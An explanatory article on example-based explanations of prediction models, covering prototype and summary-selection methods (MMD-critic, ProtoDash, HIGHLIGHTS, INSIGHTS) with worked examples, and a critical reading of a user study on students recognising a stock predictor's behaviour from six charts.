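# Can examples help people understand how a model behaves? The evidence, and how to design studies with non-expert participants

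## What are example-based explanations, and what does it mean to understand a model?

A prediction model is a computer program that takes in information and returns an estimate. A model on an intensive-care ward, for example, might use a patient's recent blood-pressure readings to forecast the next one. A learning procedure, rather than a programmer, produces most such models by fitting them to past data. The resulting model can contain so many numbers that even its makers cannot tell from reading it how it will behave. Explainable AI (XAI) is the field that tries to make these models understandable to the people who build them, use them or are accountable for them.

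Example-based explanation shows people cases, each consisting of an input and what the model did with it, and leaves them to work out the pattern. In *INSIGHTS*, Eini Porat, Gutman and colleagues (2026) tried a minimal version of this. Students looked at six charts of a stock-price predictor's output, then had to pick the same predictor's output from three candidates. The meaning of a good score on such a test depends on how one defines understanding a model, and researchers have defined it in several ways.

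### Local and global explanations

Suppose the blood-pressure model forecasts 74 millimetres of mercury for a patient whose last reading was 70. A nurse may want to know why it forecast 74. The answer would be a local explanation, because it concerns one output. A doctor deciding whether the ward should rely on the model needs a global explanation, which describes how the model behaves across patients and situations, including, for example, whether it reacts late when pressure collapses. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, suggest that people need local explanations to justify a particular decision and global ones to gain scientific understanding or look for bias.

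Local explanations can be more accurate than global ones, since a model that is complicated overall may behave simply near one case. The textbook chapter *Scope of Interpretability* illustrates this with apartment prices. Price may not rise in a straight line with floor area across all flats, but it may come close within ten square metres of a 100-square-metre flat.

Examples can help explain a single prediction or a model's overall behavior. Past cases that resemble one patient help to explain that patient's forecast. A small set of cases that conveys how the model behaves overall is an example summary, which Eini Porat and colleagues liken to an executive summary. A clinician evaluating a blood-pressure predictor might read half a dozen well-chosen episodes, but not the whole dataset. She would care more about sudden drops than about hours when pressure is stable.

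### Kinds of example

A nearest neighbour is the past case most like the one in question. A counterfactual is a case as close as possible to the one in question for which the model gives a different output. For a refused loan, it could be the same application with a slightly higher income, which the model would approve. *Natural Example-Based Explainability* (Poché, Hervier and Bakkay, 2023), a survey of the field, treats both as explanations of single outputs. Prototypes and criticisms instead summarise many cases. A prototype is a case typical of many others, and a criticism is a case that the prototypes represent badly. If the prototypes of a hospital ward's records are calm nights, a night when a patient haemorrhaged would be a criticism. *Examples are not enough, learn to criticize! Criticism for Interpretability* (Kim, Khanna and Koyejo, 2016) argued that prototypes alone are rarely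 enough to convey complex data, and that people also need criticisms to form a good mental picture of it.

Some models are agents, which take a series of actions instead of making predictions. One example is a program that drives a car round a simulated track. A demonstration shows an agent acting in a chosen situation. Ofra Amir, one of the researchers behind the stock-prediction study, had worked on summaries made of such demonstrations since the 2018 paper *HIGHLIGHTS*.

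Papers use the term "example-based" differently. *AIDE* (2024), for instance, limits it to methods that measure how much individual training cases matter to an output. The word "prototype" can also mislead. Poché and colleagues point out that most methods select prototypes without using the model, so the prototypes only summarize the dataset. A clinician who studied them would learn what the ward's patients are like, but perhaps nothing about the predictor. The charts in the stock-prediction study avoided this problem by plotting the model's predictions against the actual prices.

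### One predictor explained three ways

The main alternatives to examples are feature weights, which give each input a number for how much it counts, and rules, which describe the model's behaviour in general if-then statements. A toy version of the blood-pressure model shows how they differ. It forecasts the next reading as 0.7 times the latest reading, plus 0.2 times the one before, plus 0.1 times the one before that.

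An explanation by weights consists of those three numbers, which fully describe this toy model. For a large neural network, popular tools such as LIME and SHAP calculate weights that approximate the model's behaviour around one output. An explanation by rule might be that the forecast is above the latest reading if pressure has been falling, below it if pressure has been rising, and equal to it if pressure has been steady. An explanation by examples would show patients, such as one with readings of 90, 80 and 70 and a forecast of 74, and another with readings of 70, 80 and 90 and a forecast of 86.

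Readers who see the examples instead of the rule have to infer the rule before they can apply it, and the two patients leave room for error. One reader may conclude, correctly, that the model lags behind changes. Another, just as careful, may conclude that it moves every reading 40 per cent of the way towards 80. Both theories fit both patients exactly, but they give different forecasts for a patient who has held steady at 60. The model forecasts 60, whereas the second reader would expect it to forecast a recovery to 68. Poché and colleagues describe the same problem with pictures. A person shown two red, round objects may suppose that colour matters when the model uses shape. Microsoft's guidance for product designers recommends examples where a full explanation would be too complex to convey, but lists as a common pitfall using similarity criteria that mean nothing to users.

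Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put this inference into the language of probability. They treat explanation as teaching. A teacher picks something to show, x, in order to move a learner's beliefs towards a target conclusion about the model, Θ, and picks it with probability

P_T(x | Θ) = P_L(Θ | x) P(x) / Σ P_L(Θ | x′) P(x′).

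P_L(Θ | x) is how strongly the learner believes Θ after seeing x. P(x) is any prior preference for showing x, such as a preference for simple explanations, and the sum runs over everything the teacher could have shown. Suppose the two readers' theories are the only possible ones, and the learner starts out thinking them equally likely. Seeing the patient with falling pressure leaves the learner's belief in the lag at one half, while seeing the steady patient raises it to one. If the teacher has only those two cases and no prior preference, the probability of showing the steady patient is 1/(1 + ½), or two thirds. P_L is a guess about how people reason, and Yang and colleagues warn that a wrong guess produces unreliable and confusing explanations. They want researchers to test that part separately.

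### Why examples might suit people

The argument for explaining models with examples is that people already reason from cases. A mechanic who hears a rattle remembers another car that made it and looks first where the fault was last time. Computer scientists call this case-based reasoning, and Dodge (2022) says it comes very naturally to people. Karolczak and Stefanowski (2026), in *Overlooked and Underutilized*, draw on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's theory that people classify a thing by comparing it with a typical member of the category rather than checking it against a boundary. They add that doctors diagnose using "illness scripts", mental pictures of how a disease usually presents, and conclude that prototypes require less effort from lay readers than long lists of weights do.

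That is a position paper, and advocates of other formats can also appeal to psychology. *Rules or Weights?* (2026) suggests that weights fit people's habit of weighing factors, and rules fit their habit of sorting things by rule. Dodge also separates case-based reasoning from case-based explanation. The distinction matters because the mechanic chose which old car to recall and knows what was wrong with it, while a participant shown six charts gets cases that somebody else picked, from a system he has never used. Gates, Leake and Wilkerson observe in *Cases are King* that researchers have long counted explanation by past cases as an advantage of case-based systems, but few have studied what makes such explanations effective.

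### Understanding as something a person can do

Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, criticize explainable AI for aiming at understanding without having clearly defined it. Another textbook chapter, *Interpretability*, gives two definitions: the degree to which a person can understand the cause of a decision, and the degree to which a person can consistently predict the model's result. A person can meet one definition without meeting the other. For example, a nurse who has watched the blood-pressure model for a month may predict its results well without knowing anything about its weights.

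Researchers can define understanding by abilities that they can test. Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024), in *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, propose six: recognising what an output refers to, assessing whether it is adequate, predicting what the system will do, intervening to change that, explaining it, and designing such a system. The later abilities tend to be more demanding, but Speith and colleagues do not want every explanation to aim for them, because the abilities a person needs depend on their task. A rejected job applicant who suspects unfairness must be able to assess one decision, while an auditor must also be able to predict whether the system will keep treating people fairly.

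For an example summary, the relevant abilities lie in the middle of that range. Understanding a model, in the sense that such studies can test, means being able to anticipate, recognise or describe what it does. Recognising here means picking the model's behaviour out from alternatives, which requires more than knowing what an output refers to. People are usually meant to understand the model's qualitative behaviour, its general pattern, rather than its exact outputs. In the stock-prediction study, they could hardly have anticipated exact outputs, because the predictor repeated the previous price with some random noise added.

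A participant's feeling of having understood a model is weak evidence that they do. Speith and colleagues cite a 2002 study in which the psychologists Rozenblit and Keil had people explain everyday objects with diagrams and found that they systematically overrated their understanding. Finding an explanation convincing is no better evidence. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) had participants predict how a language model would answer a follow-up question and give their reasons. Some of the model's explanations did not address the condition that had changed in the follow-up, so participants had no stable rule to extrapolate. Others were persuasive but drew attention away from what would have settled the answer. An explanation in words, like a badly chosen example, can therefore leave people unable to predict what the model will do.

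### Who does the test, and on what task

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to who takes part and what they do.

| Level | Who takes part | What they do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Application-grounded | Domain experts | The real task, or a shortened version of it | Doctors diagnose patients with the explanation to hand |
| Human-grounded | Lay people | A simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one | Participants predict the model's output for a new input |
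| Functionally grounded | Nobody | None; researchers compute a formal stand-in for quality | Researchers count how few features a model relies on |

Human-grounded studies are cheaper and can draw on far more people. Functionally grounded studies cost the least, but Doshi-Velez and Kim think they are most appropriate once experiments with people have validated that kind of model.

Eini Porat and colleagues worked at or near all three levels. They computed how many types of known event a summary captured, which required no participants, and ran a human-grounded experiment with students. They also interviewed three intensive-care clinicians, which came closest to real use, though the clinicians only commented on summaries of a heart-rate model and made no decisions about patients. Doshi-Velez and Kim left open the question of which features a simplified task must share with the real one, and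 how strongly the students' scores count as evidence about clinicians depends on the answer.

### The vocabulary of experiments

A participant is a person who takes part in a study and whose responses the researchers analyse. A condition is one of the versions of the study experience that the researchers compare. The stock-prediction study had two conditions, each based on a summary selected by a different algorithm.

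In a between-subjects design, each participant experiences only one condition, and researchers compare the groups. *Explaining AI Without Code* (2026) randomly assigned 20 people either to generate and analyse three explanations in sequence or to work with all three together. Random assignment guards against systematic differences between the groups at the start, but with only ten people in each, the groups can still differ by chance.

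In a within-subjects design, every participant goes through every condition, so each person serves as their own comparison. Practice in one condition can improve performance in the next, so researchers vary the order. In the pilot experiment for Kim and colleagues' paper on criticisms, four participants each assigned images of animals to groups under four conditions, in a balanced order (Jitkrittum, 2017, seminar slides reproducing the paper's pages).

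A control condition is the same as the others except that its participants do not get the explanation under test. *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) showed 25 people prototypes of a car-racing agent's behaviour and gave a control group of another 25 the agent with no explanation. In the stock-prediction study, both groups saw a summary, so neither was a control group.

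Chance level is the share of correct answers that guessing would give on average. It was one third in the stock-prediction study, where each question offered three candidates, and one sixth in the animal experiment, where each question offered six groups. Individuals can beat chance by luck. Someone who guessed at all four questions in the stock-prediction study would get three or more right one time in nine. When a group beats chance by a clear margin, its members knew something, but they may have known part of it before seeing the examples, such as what a forecast generally looks like on a chart. A control group that answered the same questions without seeing the examples would show how much of the score came from prior knowledge.

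## How are the examples in a summary chosen?

A hospital with 1,000 patient records could make more than a thousand trillion different summaries of six patients each. That is too many for a program to compare, so most selection methods are greedy, meaning they repeatedly add whichever case most improves the summary until it is full. The methods define improvement differently. MMD-critic and ProtoDash choose cases that make the summary resemble the whole dataset. HIGHLIGHTS and INSIGHTS select for important moments, and then for variety among them. Teaching-based methods pick the cases from which an assumed learner could best reconstruct the model's behaviour.

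### MMD-critic

Kim and colleagues designed MMD-critic to find both prototypes and criticisms. It starts from a kernel, a function k(x, y) that measures how similar two cases are. With the usual kernels, identical cases score 1 and very different ones score close to 0. The method then measures how badly a set of m prototypes, z, matches the n cases in the dataset, x. The measure is the squared maximum mean discrepancy:

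MMD² = (1/n²) Σ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) − (2/nm) Σ k(xᵢ, zⱼ) + (1/m²) Σ k(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Each sum runs over all pairs. The first term is the average similarity within the dataset, which doesn't depend on the choice of prototypes. The second term lowers the discrepancy when the prototypes are close to many cases, and the third raises it when they are close to each other. Choosing every case in the dataset would make the discrepancy zero.

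Suppose a dataset has four cases, at the points 0, 1, 2 and 10, and the similarity of two cases is 0.5 to the power of the distance between them. Cases one step apart then have a similarity of 0.5, and cases two steps apart have a similarity of 0.25. With a single prototype, the discrepancy is 0.407 plus 1, minus twice the prototype's average similarity to the data.

| Case | Average similarity to the data | MMD² as the only prototype | Witness value once 1 is the prototype |
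|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.438 | 0.532 | −0.062 |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.406 | −0.500 |
| 2 | 0.438 | 0.530 | −0.062 |
| 10 | 0.252 | 0.904 | 0.250 |

The greedy step picks 1, which has the smallest discrepancy. To find criticisms, MMD-critic then uses the witness function, which compares the data with the prototypes at a single point:

f(x) = (1/n) Σ k(x, xᵢ) − (1/m) Σ k(x, zⱼ)

A positive value means that the prototypes under-represent that part of the data, and a negative value means that they over-represent it. Criticisms are the cases where f is furthest from zero in either direction. In this example f is furthest from zero at 1, but 1 is already a prototype and the method considers only cases that are not, so the criticism is 10. When the method picks several criticisms, it adds a term that falls if they resemble each other, which stops it from picking near-duplicates.

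Whether a case counts as a "criticism" depends on how many prototypes the summary can hold. If it could hold two, the second would be 10, because adding 10 lowers the discrepancy to 0.156, while adding 0 or 2 would leave it at about 0.22. Then 10, which had looked like an exception, would count as representative.

Greedy choice can miss the best combination, but it reaches at least 63 per cent of the best possible score if additions never lower the score and bring diminishing returns (a property called submodularity). Kim and colleagues prove that MMD-critic's score meets both requirements under strict conditions. One condition, for n cases, caps the similarity between any two different cases at 1/(n³ + 2n² − 2n − 3). That is 1/85 for four cases and about one in a billion for a thousand, so even the toy dataset fails it. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the survey *Trustworthy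 Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes the score only as approximately submodular.

### ProtoDash

Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017), in *ProtoDash*, kept the aim of matching the data but gave every prototype a weight, which must not be negative. The weights show how much of the dataset each prototype stands for. ProtoDash looks for the prototypes and weights w that maximise

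l(w) = Σ wⱼμⱼ − ½ Σ wᵢwⱼk(zᵢ, zⱼ),

where μⱼ is prototype j's average similarity to the data. In the toy dataset it also starts with 1, and gives it a weight of 0.50. It then asks how much of each remaining case's similarity to the data the current summary leaves unexplained. The answer is about 0.19 for 0 and for 2, and 0.25 for 10, so 10 comes next, with a weight of 0.25. The prototype at 1 gets twice the weight of the one at 10 because it represents itself fully and each of its neighbours by half. MMD-critic would choose the same two cases but count them equally.

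Weights matter more when a case is rare. Suppose a ward has 99 identical calm nights and one night with a haemorrhage, where calm nights have a similarity of 1 to each other and 0 to the haemorrhage. If MMD-critic chose one of each as its two prototypes, the haemorrhage would make up half the summary but only 1% of the data, giving a discrepancy of 0.48. MMD-critic picks two calm nights instead, because their discrepancy is 0.0002. ProtoDash can add the haemorrhage with a weight of 0.01 and match the data exactly. MMD-critic's criticism step might also miss the haemorrhage, because the witness function is 0.01 there and −0.01 at every calm night, so all the nights tie in absolute value.

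ProtoDash saves time by choosing each prototype using the unexplained part of each case's similarity, which is the gradient of l. A slower version of the algorithm recalculates the best weights for every candidate before choosing one. On a large retailer's customer data, Gurumoorthy and colleagues found ProtoDash more than three times faster than this version and almost as accurate. They also proved that their method works with any symmetric positive definite kernel, a much wider class than MMD-critic's guarantee allows, but their guarantee is weaker because adding weights makes the objective only weakly submodular. The same calculation also identifies criticisms, which are the cases furthest from the prototypes or with the least weight.

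ProtoDash can also choose cases from one dataset to represent another. Researchers used it to find which of a retailer's ordinary customers best represented the members of its loyalty scheme. The retailer's experts reported that 83 of the 100 customers with the highest weights joined the scheme the following year. Someone explaining a hospital's model could use ProtoDash in the same way to find the past patients who best represent those now on the ward.

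### HIGHLIGHTS

A summary that matches the data will consist mostly of ordinary moments, because most moments are ordinary. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, wanted to show people how an agent acts when its choice matters. An agent of the kind they studied has an action value, Q(s, a), for each action a in each state s: an estimate of the total future reward from taking that action and then carrying on as usual. The importance of a state is the gap between its best and worst actions:

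I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man stands next to a ghost, and running left has a value of 900 while running right has a value of 100. The importance is the difference, 800. In an empty corridor, where left is worth 500 and right 480, the importance is 20.

HIGHLIGHTS runs while the agent plays and keeps a list of the most important states. Once the list is full, a new state replaces the least important one on it only if the new state is more important. A single state would mean little to a viewer, so the algorithm saves a clip around it. In the Pac-Man experiments, a summary had five clips of 40 states each, taken from 50 simulated games, and every clip ran for ten states past the important one. A minimum gap of 50 states kept the clips from overlapping.

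This can still produce five narrow escapes from ghosts. A variant called HIGHLIGHTS-DIV therefore compares a new state only with the most similar state already on the list. Suppose the list holds two ghost escapes with importance scores of 800 and 790 and a power pellet with a score of 300, and the agent then escapes a third ghost, with a score of 750. Plain HIGHLIGHTS replaces the pellet with the new escape because the pellet has the lowest score. HIGHLIGHTS-DIV compares the new escape with one of the earlier escapes instead, and keeps the pellet because the new escape scores lower.

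Amir and Amir point out two weaknesses in their measure. In a game with many possible moves, the worst may be so absurd that no agent would consider it, yet it still inflates the gap. And the values are the agent's own, so a badly trained agent may fail to recognise a dangerous state as important. The summary may then omit the situations the agent misjudges, even though the method is meant to reveal the agent's limitations. Outsiders may also have no access to the values. *"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (2025) addresses this by estimating them from recordings of the agent's past behaviour. HIGHLIGHTS is still a common reference point. For example, *From Actions to Words* (2025), which summarises agents in text, used it as the baseline in its user study.

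### INSIGHTS

A forecaster takes no actions, so it has no action values to compare. INSIGHTS, the method behind one of the two summaries in the stock-prediction study, scores stretches of the time series instead. Its scoring rules adapt error measures from *Aiming for Relevance* (Eini-Porat, Eytan and Shalit, 2024), which argues that average error is a poor guide to a model's value in intensive care. Patients there are stable most of the time, so a model that just repeats the last reading can have a fairly low average error while missing every deterioration. In interviews, clinicians had said they cared about whether a forecast captured values outside the normal range, overall trends, and departures from a trend.

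INSIGHTS turns these into three utility functions, each of which scores a time t from the window of readings around it.

- **Trend:** U = W_h · max(Y, 0)² + W_l · max(−Y, 0)², where Y is the slope across the window. The user sets the two weights, so a falling blood pressure can count for more than a rising one.
- **Leaving the normal range:** two S-shaped curves, one at each limit of the range, added together. The score climbs as a reading passes a limit and then levels off, because a patient who is already far outside the range needs attention anyway.
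- **Sudden change:** U = (Y′ − Y)², where Y′ is the slope of the readings leading up to t.

Two patients show how the trend and sudden-change scores differ. One has pressure readings of 80, 75, 70, 65 and 60, and the other has 80, 80, 80, 70 and 60. A straight line fitted to either set falls by 5 per reading, so with weights of 1 both patients score 25 for trend. At the middle reading, the first patient's pressure was already falling by 5 per reading, which gives a sudden-change score of 0, while the second patient's had been flat, which gives 25.

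INSIGHTS ranks all the windows once for each function, which produces three queues. The first example comes from the queue whose top score is most extreme relative to the spread of scores in that queue. INSIGHTS then takes the queues in turn. From each, it pulls a few top-ranked candidates, discards any that overlap with windows already chosen, and adds the one that differs most from the summary so far. It returns the rest to the queue.

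INSIGHTS measures the difference between windows with dynamic time warping, a distance that allows parts of one series to stretch to line up with another. Compared reading by reading, the series 80, 80, 60, 60 and 80, 60, 60, 60 differ by 20 at the second position. After warping they do not differ at all, since each is a drop from 80 to 60. The algorithm picks the candidate that is farthest from its nearest window already in the summary. If one candidate is 9 and 2 away from the two chosen windows, and another is 5 and 4 away, it picks the second, because the nearest chosen window is 4 away rather than 2. The user can also ask for some windows of middling importance at the end, to show routine behaviour.

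Eini Porat and colleagues also tried INSIGHTS-critic, a version that replaces the warped distance with a rule borrowed from MMD-critic's search for criticisms. The rule picks the candidate that most shifts the summary's average, without accounting for timing.

### Teaching-based selection

None of these methods includes any account of how a viewer will generalise from the examples. Lage, Lifschitz and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring Computational User Models for Agent Policy Summarization*, treated selection as a teaching problem instead. Their method assumes a learner, M, which reconstructs the agent's whole behaviour from a summary T of k examples. It then looks for

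max ρ(π̂(T, M), π*), with |T| = k,

where π* is what the agent actually does, π̂ is the learner's reconstruction, and ρ measures how well the two agree.

The four toy cases show how this can change the choice of examples. Suppose a model answers "low" for 0 and 1 and "high" for 2 and 10, and a learner gives each case the answer of the nearest example. From examples at 1 and 2, the learner gets all four cases right. From 1 and 10, the pair that MMD-critic and ProtoDash choose, it gets 2 wrong, because 2 is closer to 1. If another model answers "high" only for 10, the learner gets all four cases right from 1 and 10, but gets 10 wrong from 1 and 2, because both of those examples are "low". A teaching-based method would show different examples for the two models, while MMD-critic and ProtoDash would show the same ones.

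Lage and colleagues compared two kinds of learner. An imitation learner copies what the agent did in similar states. An inverse-reinforcement learner infers what the agent values, such as blue squares on a grid, and then plans as the agent would. In simulations on a grid, a small Pac-Man game and a model of HIV treatment, each learner usually did best with summaries made for it. With two of the grid summaries, the imitation learner reconstructed 63 per cent of the unseen actions from its own summary and 24 per cent from the other learner's. The inverse-reinforcement learner reconstructed 91 per cent from its own and 20 per cent from the other. Lage and colleagues chose those two summaries because they showed the pattern, so the gap may usually be smaller.

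People who later saw these summaries predicted far fewer actions than the matching simulated learner, so neither model of the learner fits people well. Other researchers have modeled the learner differently. Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, used a modified neural network to simulate a person and chose training images that would lead it to the same label as an image classifier, even when that label was wrong. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning Approach for Policy Summarization* (2025) argues that importance-based methods such as HIGHLIGHTS ignore what viewers already believe. Its method updates an estimate of those beliefs as it selects demonstrations.

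### Which methods take the model into account

| Method | What decides the choice | What it needs from the model |
|---|---|---|
| MMD-critic | Match between summary and dataset | Nothing, unless the kernel uses a model's internal features |
| ProtoDash | The same match, with weights | Nothing, with the same exception |
| HIGHLIGHTS | Gap between best and worst action | Action values |
| INSIGHTS | Trend, range and sudden change in the series, then variety | Nothing, with the standard functions |
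| Teaching-based selection | How well an assumed learner reconstructs the behaviour | Outputs for many cases |

The kernel can, however, make the choice of examples depend on the model. When Kim and colleagues applied MMD-critic to photographs of dogs, they measured similarity with features from a neural network, so the choice reflected how that network represents images. Yang and colleagues describe MMD-critic as a way of teaching people the distribution of the data as the network represents it. A method that ignores the model can also be changed to use it. *Alike Parts* (Karolczak and Stefanowski, 2026) favours prototypes for which the model relied on different features. On six benchmark datasets, a simple substitute for the model, built from the prototypes, reproduced the model's predictions as faithfully with this change as without it, and sometimes more faithfully.

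INSIGHTS belongs with the data-only methods, although Eini Porat and colleagues write that it summarises behaviour relevant to the model, whereas prototype methods summarise the data. The formulas in *Aiming for Relevance* compared the forecast with the truth, but the INSIGHTS versions contain only the series itself, so that summaries can include the model's successes as well as its failures. As a result, two forecasters running on the same ward would get the same six episodes, with only the plotted forecasts differing. This makes it easy to compare them side by side, but it is less helpful if one of them goes wrong on quiet stretches that score low on every function.

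A period with little change can also be the most informative example, as it was for the toy blood-pressure model, where one patient's pressure stayed at 60. INSIGHTS gives that patient a score of zero for both trend and sudden change, so he would rank highly only if the user had set the lower limit of the normal range above 60.

### The event-capture experiment

Eini-Porat and colleagues first compared the methods on 1,000 simulated series of 500 steps each, which they had created for *Aiming for Relevance*. The series contained four types of event at known positions: gradual trends, two kinds of sudden surge, and values outside the normal range. Every method chose from the same windows. The researchers measured the share of event types that appeared in a summary and the share of its examples that contained any event. The results below are for summaries of six examples, the size that students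 later saw.

| Method | Event types captured | Examples containing an event |
|---|---|---|
| INSIGHTS with time warping | 100% | 100% |
| INSIGHTS-critic | 75% | 100% |
| ProtoDash | 75% | 100% |
| Random choice | 25% | 17% |
| MMD-critic | 0% | 0% |

INSIGHTS captured only one more of the four event types than ProtoDash, and with ten examples ProtoDash also captured all four. Eini Porat and colleagues attribute the difference to timing. They explain that without warping, a surge and the same surge one step later can look like two different events, and both take up space in the summary. The result for INSIGHTS-critic supports this explanation, since it uses the same utility functions as INSIGHTS without warping and also missed one type.

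The comparison also favours INSIGHTS because its three functions score trends, sudden changes and abnormal values, and the events were of those same three kinds. ProtoDash and MMD-critic had no such description of what to look for. A user who knows what matters in a field can supply one, so this is a fair test of whether INSIGHTS does what its user asks. It is weaker evidence of how the method would handle important events that nobody had thought to describe.

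The large gap between MMD-critic and ProtoDash is harder to explain, since both try to match the data. Part of the answer may be that weights let ProtoDash include rare cases that MMD-critic would leave out, as in the ward with one haemorrhage. The weights do not explain why all six of ProtoDash's examples contained an event, when its first choice should be a typical case. The kernel may be responsible, because some kernels give high similarity scores to any case with large values. Changing MMD-critic's mix of prototypes and criticisms did not help it much.

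A second test used 120 overnight recordings of brain activity from sleeping people. The events were features that sleep specialists look for, such as brief arousals and bursts of fast waves called spindles. INSIGHTS captured 80 per cent of the event types at every summary size, and all its examples contained an event, while random choice scored zero on both measures. ProtoDash and MMD-critic never finished, exhausting a server with 500 gigabytes of memory even on 30 per cent of the recordings. Their running time grows with the square of the dataset's size, whereas INSIGHTS mostly sorts its queues, so its time grows only slightly faster than the dataset. That is a strong practical argument for INSIGHTS. The 80 per cent figure deserves some caution, though, because signal-processing software had labelled the events and INSIGHTS ranked the windows by standard event-detection features, so the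 labels and the method may have relied on much the same signals.

Neither test involved the forecasts. If the researchers had replaced a forecaster that copies the last value with one that is never wrong, INSIGHTS would have chosen the same windows and scored the same 100 per cent. Event capture measures whether a summary shows occasions when a model's behaviour might be revealing. People still have to work out the behaviour, and they may need examples that count as wasted under this measure. One clinician interviewed by Eini Porat and colleagues said an example with no events could be informative because it shows what the model does routinely. A summary containing only emergencies can also mislead. Amir and Amir warn that viewers may give too much weight to particular events unless the summary conveys how often such situations arise.

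Eini Porat and colleagues used the experiment's results to choose which summaries people would see. They included the two leading methods, INSIGHTS and ProtoDash, in the stock-prediction study and left out random choice and MMD-critic. The study therefore did not test whether students would learn less from a summary that captured few events or none.

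## Could students work out a stock predictor's behaviour from six examples?

Eini Porat and colleagues tested whether summaries help people by building a predictor so simple that they knew exactly what there was to learn about it. It forecasts a share's next price by adding random noise to the previous price. They fitted it to the share prices of Microsoft, Amazon and General Electric from October 1990 (or the year the company went public, if later) to October 2023. Students who had seen six charts of its forecasts could usually recognise its output elsewhere, whether INSIGHTS or ProtoDash had chosen the charts. It is less certain that students learned more from the INSIGHTS charts than from the ProtoDash ones.

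### What the forecasts look like

Forecasters call a model that repeats the last value naive. Duke University's *Simple forecasting models* gives the formula as

Ŷₜ = Yₜ₋₁,

where Ŷₜ is the forecast for time t and Yₜ₋₁ is the actual value one step earlier. The model is better than its name suggests. Share prices often resemble a random walk, in which each change is a random step that owes nothing to earlier ones. One theory of why, which *Movement-Prediction-Adjusted Naïve Forecast* (2024) mentions, is the efficient market hypothesis. If today's price already reflects everything that traders know, past prices cannot help anyone predict tomorrow's. When a series is a pure random walk whose steps average zero, no forecast beats repeating the last value, as *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) explains. The noise in the students' predictor makes its forecasts worse, but it also gives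 the line a jitter that a viewer may come to recognise.

Suppose a share costs $100 on each of the first three days, jumps to $108 on the fourth and stays there. The table compares the naive forecast, without noise, with two other simple forecasts. The other two are illustrations, not the alternatives that the students saw.

| Day | Actual price | Repeat the last price | Average the last three prices | Continue the last change |
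|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $108 | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| 5 | $108 | $108 | $102.67 | $116 |
| 6 | $108 | $108 | $105.33 | $108 |
| 7 | $108 | $108 | $108 | $108 |

All three forecasters miss the jump. On a chart, the naive forecast makes the same sharp step as the price, one day late. The average climbs gradually, and the forecaster that continues the last change overshoots before it settles. The three lines coincide during the flat days before the jump, so a viewer could not tell the forecasters apart from flat stretches alone, but one sudden change would be enough. INSIGHTS looks for sudden changes, which is a good reason to expect it to help with this predictor.

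The same chart can also mislead. The naive line misses the jump by $8, but on a chart covering 100 days it sits only a hundredth of the chart's width to the right of the price. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* warns that readers notice this small horizontal gap and overlook the vertical one, which is the actual error. A predictor with no foresight can look excellent as a result. More complex models of such series also tend to trail the price in much the same way, so the students might well meet the behaviour they saw in a real forecasting system.

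### What the participants did

Eini Porat and colleagues advertised through university announcements and social media to reach students of science, technology, engineering and mathematics, who would act as "semi-expert users". Each participant received $8 for a 15-minute session, and the best performers entered a raffle for a $20 bonus. The researchers excluded people who were colour-blind or could not read graphs well.

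The session began with an introduction to the type of chart and a basic question to check that the participant could read it. Participants then saw the summary, which consisted of six charts. ProtoDash chose the charts for 54 participants, and INSIGHTS chose them for the other 49. Both groups saw the same predictor on different stretches of price history.

Participants then had to answer an open question, "How do you think the model works". Eini Porat and colleagues included it to make people think about the summary, and did not report a tally of the answers. The question may have raised the scores, because people who explain something to themselves tend to learn it better. A manager who only looked through the same six charts might do worse. But since both groups answered the question, it should not have favoured one summary over the other.

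The test had four questions. Each showed a share's price history with three candidate forecasts, and participants had to pick the one that came from the predictor in the summary. This is an identification task, so they did not have to calculate a forecast or describe a rule. The session ended with a short questionnaire on trust, satisfaction with the explanation and how demanding the task was.

### How they scored

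| | ProtoDash summary | INSIGHTS summary |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54 | 49 |
| Correct answers | 68% | 77% |
| 95% confidence interval | 62% to 74% | 71% to 83% |

Guessing at random among the three candidates would have produced a score of about 33 per cent. Both groups did far better (p < 0.01), meaning that guessing alone would produce scores this high less than one time in a hundred. Some of the correct answers will still have been lucky guesses. If participants either knew an answer or guessed at random, a score of 68 per cent means that they knew about 52 per cent of the answers, and 77 per cent means about 66 per cent. People often have partial knowledge, which this calculation ignores, but it gives a rough idea of how much luck contributed.

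The difference between the summaries was nine percentage points, or roughly one extra correct answer for every three participants. The p-value was 0.08, which means that if the two summaries were equally good, a difference at least this large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The result was therefore not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a chance of less than one in twenty.

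Most of the difference came from two of the four questions, on which the INSIGHTS group scored about 20 percentage points higher. On the other two, about 80 per cent of answers were correct from the start. If both groups scored 80 per cent on the easier pair, then, based on the overall averages, the ProtoDash group would have scored about 56 per cent on the harder pair and the INSIGHTS group about 74 per cent.

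Eini Porat and colleagues take this as a sign that INSIGHTS helps most where a question requires deeper understanding. They may be right, and this fits the idea that varied examples help a viewer rule out more alternatives. But the harder questions seem to have been classed as harder only because fewer people in the ProtoDash group got them right. Sorting questions by one group's score exaggerates the other group's advantage, because a question on which the ProtoDash group was just unlucky will be counted in the harder pair. A question can also be hard because a wrong candidate looks like the right one, in which case it tests participants' eyesight as much as their understanding. The researchers could have settled this by ranking the questions by difficulty before collecting answers.

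Graduate students scored higher than undergraduates and also gained more from the INSIGHTS summary. Eini Porat and colleagues consider this important because they think graduates are more similar to the people who would use such summaries.

In the questionnaire, the INSIGHTS group rated the explanation as more complete (p = 0.03) and the task as less demanding (p = 0.04). They also rated their summary as a better reflection of the model's reliability. The other ratings did not differ significantly. These results are modest because, with eight unrelated questions and no real difference between the groups, at least one p-value would fall below 0.05 about a third of the time. The naive predictor's charts could also easily make someone think they understood the predictor when they did not.

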